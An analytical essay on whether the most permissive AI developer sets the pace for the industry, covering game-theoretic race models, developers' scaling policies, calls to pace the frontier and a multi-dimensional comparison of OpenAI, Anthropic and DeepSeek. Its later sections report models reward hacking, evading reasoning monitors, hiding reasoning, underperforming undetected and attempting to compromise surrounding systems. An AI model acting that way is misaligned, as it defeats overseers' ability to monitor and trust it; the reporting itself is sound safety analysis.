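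The average level did fall to about the best one. It was 6.06 in Wyoming with equal starting tokens, 6.45 with unequal ones, and 5.97 in the groups of six in Bologna. The Wyoming students also put less effort into fighting each other than theory predicted, with 19.3 units per group under equal tokens and 24.0 under unequal ones, compared with predictions of about 36 and 37.5. Yet they earned only 25% to 50% of the best possible total, and the Bologna groups earned 34%, about half of what theory predicted.

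Outcomes varied widely around the average. In Bologna, the level was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases, zero or lower in about 23%, and at least 15 in about 16%. Abatayo and colleagues attribute a loss of 22% of the best possible total to wasted effort and 44% to missing the best level. When only two teams played, the loss from missing the best level was 8%. With six teams, each had to guess how far five others would push in either direction, and their guesses improved only slowly over the rounds. The power to counteract a free driver can therefore correct the average level and still leave everyone worse off.

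### People with the same goal

In the geoengineering experiments, the level was too high because players wanted different things. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studied the original unilateralist's curse, in which everyone has the same goal. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, while others had members of the public play games for money.

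People tended to act as soon as their own information made acting look slightly better than not acting, even if others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from an action that looked worthwhile. The readiness to act was usually stronger, so harmful actions went ahead too often. The exception was when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Fear of responsibility then made harmful actions less frequent.

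Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a classroom simulation of one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private hint about where the prize is, along with the hint's reliability, from 51% to 100%. A player whose hint points to B must decide how reliable the hint has to be before insisting on B.

As in the earlier yes-or-no models, the others' restraint counts as evidence against acting, so the best threshold rises with the number of players. *Rational Unilateralists* traces this reasoning to a 1998 paper by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, who applied it to jury verdicts. If reliability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the best common threshold t for N players satisfies

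t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(N−1) = 1

The first factor is the odds in favour of B from a hint that is just reliable enough to act on. The second reduces those odds for each other player who has held back. The thresholds people actually used, as Baldava fits them to Lewis and colleagues' data, hardly rose with group size. The last two columns of the table show how often a group would open B when the prize is in A.

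| Players | Threshold people used | Best threshold | Errors at people's threshold | Errors at best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 45% | 12% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 93% | 6% |

These error rates are calculated from the rules of the game, assuming that everyone in a group has the same threshold. Real thresholds varied widely, which probably makes errors more common, because the most impulsive player decides.

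In groups of three, people were about as cautious as they should have been. In larger groups they were much too ready to act, apparently because they barely accounted for how many others could act too. In Baldava's fit, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased the threshold by about four percentage points, which would make a group of three slightly too cautious but makes little difference to a group of fifty.

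Frontier developers are few and know the stakes are high, so the fear of sole responsibility could restrain them too. But a developer that expects a rival to reach the same level soon may not feel solely responsible. None of these experiments combines the two problems by having people with the same goal choose an amount based on different estimates, so none tests the overshoot calculated for that case.

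### What has to hold for AI

The free-driver result carries over to AI only if going further is cheap for the company that wants to. In Heyen and colleagues' model, both the cost of acting and the loss from missing one's preferred level grow with the square of the amount. Suppose one country wants 10 units of cooling and another wants 2. If the cost of producing an amount of cooling is a quarter of the loss from missing one's preferred level by the same amount, the first country acts alone and produces 8 units, well above the joint best of 5.6. If the cost is twice the loss, the first country produces only 3.3 units, which is too little for the group because the joint best is 4. A large training run is expensive, but a company that expects customers to pay for it may not treat the expense as a reason to stop.

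Others must also be unable to undo the result. Weitzman says that if anyone can freely reverse what anyone else does, the outcome is anarchy, with no defined level. He thinks the highest preferred level prevails in geoengineering because geoengineering is difficult to counteract. For AI, the equivalent condition is that no rival or government can lower capability or access once a company has raised it. Making up for some of the harm afterwards, for example by repairing software flaws that a model has exposed, could make the level less damaging but would not lower it.

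Finally, Weitzman's model requires a single scale, on which each party likes a level less the further it is from the one it prefers. Countries can be ranked by how much sulphate they want. But if one AI company wants a more capable model and another wants a wider release, neither has the highest preferred level overall, so Weitzman's model does not identify a free driver.

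## Whether the most permissive AI developer sets the level for the industry

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, describes something close to a free driver. Anthropic writes that if one company paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

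The most permissive developer could set the level for the industry by reaching a higher level than anyone else, by prompting rivals to match it, or by leading them to weaken their safeguards. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company could build the world's most capable model while its competitors ignored it, and a company with a mediocre model and no safeguards could tempt better-equipped rivals to loosen theirs.

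### Willingness and means

A company that would happily go very far may lack the chips to do so. Each developer therefore reaches the lower of two levels, the one it is willing to reach and the one it is able to reach. The highest of these results is the level for the industry:

level reached = highest value of min(willing, able)

| Developer | Willing to reach | Able to reach | Reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
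| A | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 |

In this example B sets the industry's level at 6, although A is much more permissive. Persuading A to accept a limit of 7 would change nothing today, but persuading B to stop at 5 would lower the level to 5. Selling A enough chips to reach 9 would raise the level by three units, even if no developer changed its mind about the risks.

However, developers' abilities tend to grow. Suppose A's ability rises by one unit a year while B and C keep to their limits. A draws level with B after two years, reaches 8 after four and 9 after five. B could have gone to 8 immediately, so its restraint delays that level by four years. In general, a leader's restraint delays a level by the time the next willing developer needs to reach it. The most permissive developer is therefore more likely to set the highest level in the long run than at any given moment.

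For frontier AI that time may be fairly long. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay from September 2026, Alberto argues that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up, citing revenues, benchmark scores and a recent mathematical result. This is one commentator's reading, but if he is right, the highest capability currently depends on how far those two companies are willing to go, and other, more reckless companies have little effect on it.

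Governments can also stop a developer that is both willing and able. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls. To cover such cases, the formula needs a third quantity inside the brackets, the level the law allows.

The most permissive developer has more influence over what people can use without safeguards. Since anyone can try to strip the safeguards from published weights, the highest capability available without safeguards is roughly that of the best downloadable model. If such models trail the frontier by six months, capabilities that a leading company offers with safeguards in January become available without them in July, and the company that publishes the weights makes that decision for everyone.

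The lag also affects what a pause by the leader achieves. If the leader stops for two months and the publishers work independently of it, they narrow the gap from six months of progress to four. If they instead depend on distilling the leader's answers, a stronger model may be of little use to them until the leader releases it, so a pause in release could slow them too.

### Whether rivals follow

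So far B and C have kept to fixed limits. If each became willing to match the best existing model, C would move from 5 to 6, but the industry's level would stay at 6 because matching does not move the leader. If each wanted to be *ahead*, C would go to 7, its maximum, and B would respond by going to 8, while A would stay at 4 and take no part. A race can thus push the level as high as the best-equipped developer can go, even if no company in it was unusually permissive to begin with.

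Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning that leads to such a race before arguing against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) In their table of payoffs, two actors who both hold back get 3 each and two who both race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

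They think these payoffs are inaccurate because racing increases the chance of a catastrophe that would also strike the winner, and winning may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect. One actor's decision to race also makes the other more likely to race. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. On this view, a permissive developer leads its rivals to race mainly by convincing them that it will not stop.

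OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 offer limited evidence. In August it halted training on its latest model for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It halted training of its most capable models again in September, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates the restart to 1 October. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

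Rivals' releases during those weeks do not show whether they were exploiting the pause. A frontier model takes months to prepare, so any model released within two weeks of a competitor's pause was almost certainly in preparation already. The rivals' next training runs would be better evidence. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models, the first and usually largest stage of training, by six weeks. This is the opposite of speeding up to exploit the pause. But Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incidents, and it may not have been reacting to OpenAI at all.

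Four companies released eight models in mid-November, which looks more like a race. The companies may have been trying to keep up with one another, or their schedules may have coincided, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

OpenAI's willingness also changed for reasons that had little to do with its rivals. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that its Astra model might reach the top risk category for cybersecurity. A developer that learns something alarming about its own model may stop even while a competitor continues, although OpenAI's restraint delayed its next releases by weeks and set no lasting limit.

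### Why a close rival weakens safeguards

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can erode safeguards even when every team has the same attitude to risk. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

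A safe system is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e = 0, the teams don't mind which of them builds a safe system, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It could then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

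s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The leader always wins in this version of the model. A second team close behind makes the outcome more dangerous, even if that team is no more permissive than the leader. A permissive company that is far behind has no effect on the leader's safeguards.

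Knowledge of one another's progress matters as well. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes a disaster more likely. So does giving teams more information about capabilities, because a leader that knows its lead is narrow has a reason to cut corners. Both results have exceptions. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger because a weak team that took a gamble is less likely to win. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

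Armstrong and colleagues call the process a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until nobody gains by going further. In the model, AI development is a race with one finish line, and the percentages depend on invented values of e and μ. But the argument about narrow leads requires only that precautions take time and that being first is valuable. Frontier developers also publish test results for their models, so each has some idea of how close the others are.

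### What developers have promised about their rivals

Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of a developer changing its commitments because of what others might do. In 2024 it still described itself as committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", a promise that applied whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic gave this up in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that the total risk depends on several developers, so if a careful one paused alone while careless ones continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the world could end up less safe. The company now publishes one set of measures that it plans to take whatever other developers do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to following alone.

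Both versions add that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the pledge because it *expected* careless rivals, so a developer can weaken its commitments before a permissive rival has done anything. Weaker commitments need not mean weaker safeguards, however, and Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the weights.

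An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
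| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that its risks are contained | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The list omits the case that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, a close rival with weak safeguards. For situations not on the list, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026 it revised the policy to make clear that it might pause.

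Anthropic's promise to match competitors' strong protections applies only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has them. One careless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise, but only if that company has a highly capable model or soon will. A permissive developer's means limit its influence on this commitment, just as they limit its influence on the highest level reached.

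Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead broadly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result that a wide lead leaves room for caution. But in their model caution declines steadily as the lead narrows, whereas Anthropic's obligation ends altogether once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The policy doesn't define "significant", so the company decides when that happens. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks other developers already impose, it must publish a comparison with them. If that argument plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

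The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards also had to remain more protective than the other developer's.

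A permissive rival could thus lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards, but they would have to remain stricter than the rival's. This requirement would also stop two companies with the same rule from repeatedly relaxing their safeguards in response to each other. If one relaxed its safeguards to just above the other's level, the other could not relax in return, because it would already be the less strict of the two. A company with no such rule could still lead both to relax their safeguards by releasing a dangerous system with hardly any.

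### Pausing, racing and the options in between

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2013 model but replaces its scale of safety with a choice between two policies, pausing and racing. Two states compete to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. A state that pauses has a safety of 1, while one that races has a safety of 0.85, or a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

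They consider two options more realistic than a continuous scale because, in their view, governments either pause completely or race. But they add that a third option, in which a state continues development while paying more attention to safety, would be even more realistic. Their pause is also milder than it sounds, because a state that pauses can still win the race, though with lower odds.

The outcome depends mainly on C, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and capability largely decides the winner (σ = 0.1). In the model, both states then race if C is below about 1.6 and pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the result depends on what each state expects the other to do.

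The result changes when one state has a clear lead. If it is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale of capability and C is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the other does, while the laggard does best to race. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still wins 62% of the time, so the more permissive state often does not determine the outcome. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 6% (38% of 15%), compared with 15% if both had raced.

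This counts against Anthropic's worry that a lone pause could make the world less safe, at least for a developer with a comfortable lead. If the two developers were equally capable, a lone pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%. The model also leaves out part of Anthropic's argument, that a careful developer can contribute less to safety research if it falls behind.

Limiting states to two policies makes a joint pause look more stable than it is. With C = 3 and equally capable states, a state that abandons a joint pause to race lowers its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.33, so both should keep to the pause. But suppose a state can give up any amount of safety for a proportional gain in speed. Extending the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to this case gives the following payoffs for a state whose rival is still pausing completely.

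| Safety chosen | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 (pause) | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.97 | 57% | 0.506 |
| 0.95 | 62% | 0.498 |
| 0.85 (race) | 82% | 0.327 |

A state does not gain from a large cut in safety, but it gains slightly from a cut of 0.03. The other state then has a similar reason to cut, and the first has a reason to cut further. In this extension the process ends when both have a safety of 0.8. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%, higher than if both had raced under the original rules, and each state's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to −0.2. A joint pause withstands small cuts only if C is at least 4.

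Armstrong and colleagues described this ratchet, which can't be seen when the only choices are to pause or to race. Governments may well face only those two choices, but developers have many smaller options, such as testing for a week less or loosening a filter slightly, so the 2013 model probably describes them better. Developers who agree to "pause" would need to specify how much caution that requires, or each could comply in name while slightly reducing its precautions.

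### Calls for a common pace

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune, they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI accepted that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed that developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

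In the earlier example, if B alone stops at 5, the industry's level falls to 5, but A reaches 5 after a year and then passes it. A common limit of 5 would still hold as A's resources grew, and it would remove B's and C's reason to outrun each other.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. Of the three proposals, Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access.

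OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access on the day the essay appeared. One developer had prompted another to commit to a stronger safeguard, though the promise was about inspection and required neither company to slow down. For the next step, Amodei wants government support because some agreements between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. But Altman, according to The Indian Express, saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on shared standards.

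Evaluators could make a common limit credible by confirming that each company respects it. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should take some care over what they disclose. If they reveal how close the competitors are, and no agreement restrains the companies, a leader could learn that it has less room for caution than it thought. A report on whether each company had kept its safety commitments would carry less of this risk.

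Later in the year, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal for common standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to cross a defined capability limit. More careful companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that the proposal's main measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between laboratories.

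Some critics objected to the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives. A uniform limit on the rate of progress tends to preserve the companies' existing ranking. In the race models, a company with a secure lead develops AI more safely, so the limit could reduce the danger and still give one company a great deal of power. Karpf objects to this concentration of power and doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

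President Trump rejected a slowdown more bluntly, Alberto reports, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Many people in the United States have long feared that a pause would give China the advantage, and a limit that bound only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue.

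How serious this is depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Under the formula, they would set the highest level only once their means had grown past the American limit, so the United States would keep its lead if it slowed down for less time than their lag. Alberto suggests that China is far enough behind for the United States to slow down without losing its lead. If he is wrong, the slowdown would have to be shorter, but some slowdown would still be possible unless the two countries were level.

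Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If they all did so, they would limit release while their internal models kept improving as fast as before.

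## Compute, capability and release: why developers have no single ranking of permissiveness

A company that followed Musk's suggestion would become less permissive about release but not about internal development. A developer makes at least eight choices of degree, and it can be more permissive than a rival on some and less permissive on others. The calculations so far leave this out because they place every developer on a single scale, on which one company is always the most permissive.

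| Dimension | What a higher level means |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining compute | More computing in the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | More computing in later training, when the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores |
| Compute at time of use | More computing per task, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts |
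| Tools | More freedom to run code, browse the internet or operate other software |
| Internal use | The model does more of the company's own work |
| Safeguards | Weaker limits on what the model will do |
| Access | More people can use the model |
| Weights | Anyone can download, run and alter a copy |

### How the dimensions come apart

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

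Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attributes this to new methods in post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. In its rough illustration, a developer using older methods might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, cutting its training compute by almost nine tenths.

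Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time rather than holding back, because rivals were ahead in coding and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so the size of a final training run is a poor guide to a company's total effort.

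More pretraining does not guarantee a better model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch still expected OpenAI to return to bigger runs, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did so with GPT-6 Astra.

A developer can also limit one kind of training while continuing others. After the two-week pause in August 2026, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work but kept some larger reinforcement-learning runs on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

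Extra compute at the time of use can partly replace better training. In OpenAI's browser test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in two attempts 53% of the time (1 − 0.685²), about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in one. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails on a difficult flaw is likely to fail on it again.

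The developer only partly controls this dimension, because it sets prices and usage limits but users decide how much to spend within them. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts, and Infobae gives its price as a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's for the same amount of text. Users can thus afford many more attempts with a cheaper model that is nearly as skilled.

Developers can make choices about tools and internal use separately from choices about training. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists isolated test environments and restricted tools among the company's requirements for work on Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external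 deployment. A company could refuse to sell a model and still use it to write most of the code for its successor.

A developer can release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, as are the 5.2 versions that followed. The first Fable model passed high-risk requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its users therefore had access to less capability for those requests than for others.

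OpenAI similarly gave ordinary subscribers GPT-6 Astra but initially kept its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a smaller group with separate approval. But access does not always reflect what a company wanted. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request.

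People who run their own copy of a model can leave out a hosted service's filters, so the Chinese developer DeepSeek tests candidates for publication without them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Its policy of December 2026 has three tiers, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out:

| Capability of the model | Rule for publishing its weights |
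| --- | --- |
| Below the strongest existing open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek must analyse and reduce the risks, test without safeguards, approve the release explicitly and consider releasing in stages |
| At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can document a sufficient safety margin |

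DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a model can be at the frontier for one risk and well below it for another.

### When one developer is more permissive than another

Developer A *dominates* developer B if A's level is at least as high as B's on every dimension and higher on at least one. Only then is A more permissive than B no matter how one weighs the dimensions.

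Dominance becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose two developers never tie, and their orders on different dimensions are independent. The chance that one dominates the other is then 1/2 with two dimensions, 1/4 with three and 1/128 with eight. These figures are probably too low, because real choices are related. For example, a company with many chips can do more of both kinds of training.

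Among OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, none dominates another in what it has done so far.

| Dimension | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General capability | About level with Anthropic | About level with OpenAI | Behind both |
| Capability in AI research | Released a model it rates High for self-improvement | Deliberately limited some gains in its latest model | Probably behind both |
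| Help for ordinary users with finding software flaws | Tightened its default limits in November | Allows searches for flaws in source code | Users can remove the limits from downloaded weights |
| Weights of the strongest models | Private | Private | Open to publication, on conditions |

The first row relies on thezvi's report that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on Epoch's capability index, and on Alberto's view that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. OpenAI went further than Anthropic in AI research, but Anthropic seems to go further in helping with software flaws, so neither goes further on every dimension. DeepSeek goes furthest in releasing weights but trails on capability. The table leaves out dimensions on which the companies publish no comparable figures, such as compute at time of use. Including them would not put one developer ahead of another on every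 dimension if it already trails on one.

The comparison on software flaws is the least certain. Anthropic lets users search source code for vulnerabilities at every access level of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI concedes that its limits hamper some legitimate vulnerability research. But the two companies set different limits, and neither publishes a full list of what it blocks.

The table also shows the levels developers have reached, which depend on their resources as well as their willingness to go further. DeepSeek may trail on capability because it lacks chips. If it would go as far as OpenAI with the same resources, it could be the most permissive of the three on every row, and nobody could tell that from its models alone.

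### How the order changes with the harm

For misuse of AI by criminals in cyberattacks, the table suggests that DeepSeek is the most permissive, followed by Anthropic and then OpenAI. For the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage, the order is exactly reversed. (A permissive company is not necessarily the most dangerous one. A weak model without safeguards may help an attacker less than a strong model whose safeguards sometimes fail.)

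Developers are harder to rank by how much they risk losing control of their models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks that the safety startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, so OpenAI's model looks better controlled on this measure. But in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Anthropic has a similar worry about Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

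Google's position on the tracker varies even more. Its Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions in the material it reads, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. But its Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward-hacking rate of 62.8%, among the worst that iAfrica lists. Differences in size may partly explain the contrast between the two models, but a single rank for Google would hide it.

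The same problem arises when one company replaces a model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, Sol tried to compromise surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor and could underperform without detection when testers instructed it to. Both the improved behaviour and the greater difficulty of monitoring matter for loss of control.

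### A combination that nobody chose

The free driver on a single scale imposes a level that at least one party wants, but when there are several dimensions, the industry can end up with one developer's capability and another's openness, a combination no developer chose.

Suppose the harm from misuse is proportional to capability times openness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Developer A builds a powerful model and tightly restricts access to it, while Developer B publishes a weaker one.

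| Situation | Capability | Openness | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's model alone | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| B's model alone | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| B's model after closing half the gap with A | 7 | 9 | 63 |
| A's full capability with B's openness | 9 | 9 | 81 |

A would never have published its model, and B could not have built one as capable. The last situation may be worse than either would accept.

Such mismatches are likely if developers choose independently. With five developers and three dimensions, the chance that the same developer goes furthest on all three is 1 in 25. Otherwise, the highest levels come from at least two developers, and they combine into one dangerous system only if capability passes from one developer to another.

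Distillation can move B's next model part of the way towards A's capability. Both leading companies treat this as a threat. When requests to Fable 5 looked like distillation, Anthropic passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation with GPT-6.2.

Anyone who stole a model's weights would gain its whole capability at once. The thief, rather than the developer, would then decide who had access to the model, how to use it and with what safeguards. A thief who wanted an advantage over others might keep it secret. OpenAI's precautions for Astra included encrypting saved copies of the model during development.

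The combination can also arise over time. Epoch expects frontier capabilities to become widely available without restrictions in less than a year. DeepSeek's policy would prevent it from publishing a frontier model without a documented safety margin, but its tiers are relative, so a model at the frontier today may fall into a lower tier once others have moved ahead, even though its capabilities have not changed.

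### Legal thresholds for training compute

Some laws use training compute to determine which developers face the most supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times as many.

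Compute thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so regulators need not wait for a dangerous result. The figure does not depend on the choice of test, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately performing badly. Few small companies can afford enough compute to exceed the threshold, so most avoid the paperwork.

A permissiveness scale based on training compute, however, would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 performed better. The scale could instead use *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. In Epoch's illustration, the $22 million recipe would count the same as the $202 million one. But this adjustment requires measuring how much algorithms have improved, and Epoch warns that the result varies with the benchmark.

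Even unadjusted compute is difficult to count. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. The European Act counts the generation of synthetic data, and California's law counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. These rules help, but they leave room for argument about which training compute belongs to which model.

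The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more fundamental objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers improve performance mainly by using more compute when a model answers, its capability no longer depends only on training. A model below the legal threshold could then outperform one above it if given enough compute for each task. In the browser test, for example, a second attempt might close much of the gap between two generations without adding to the training total.

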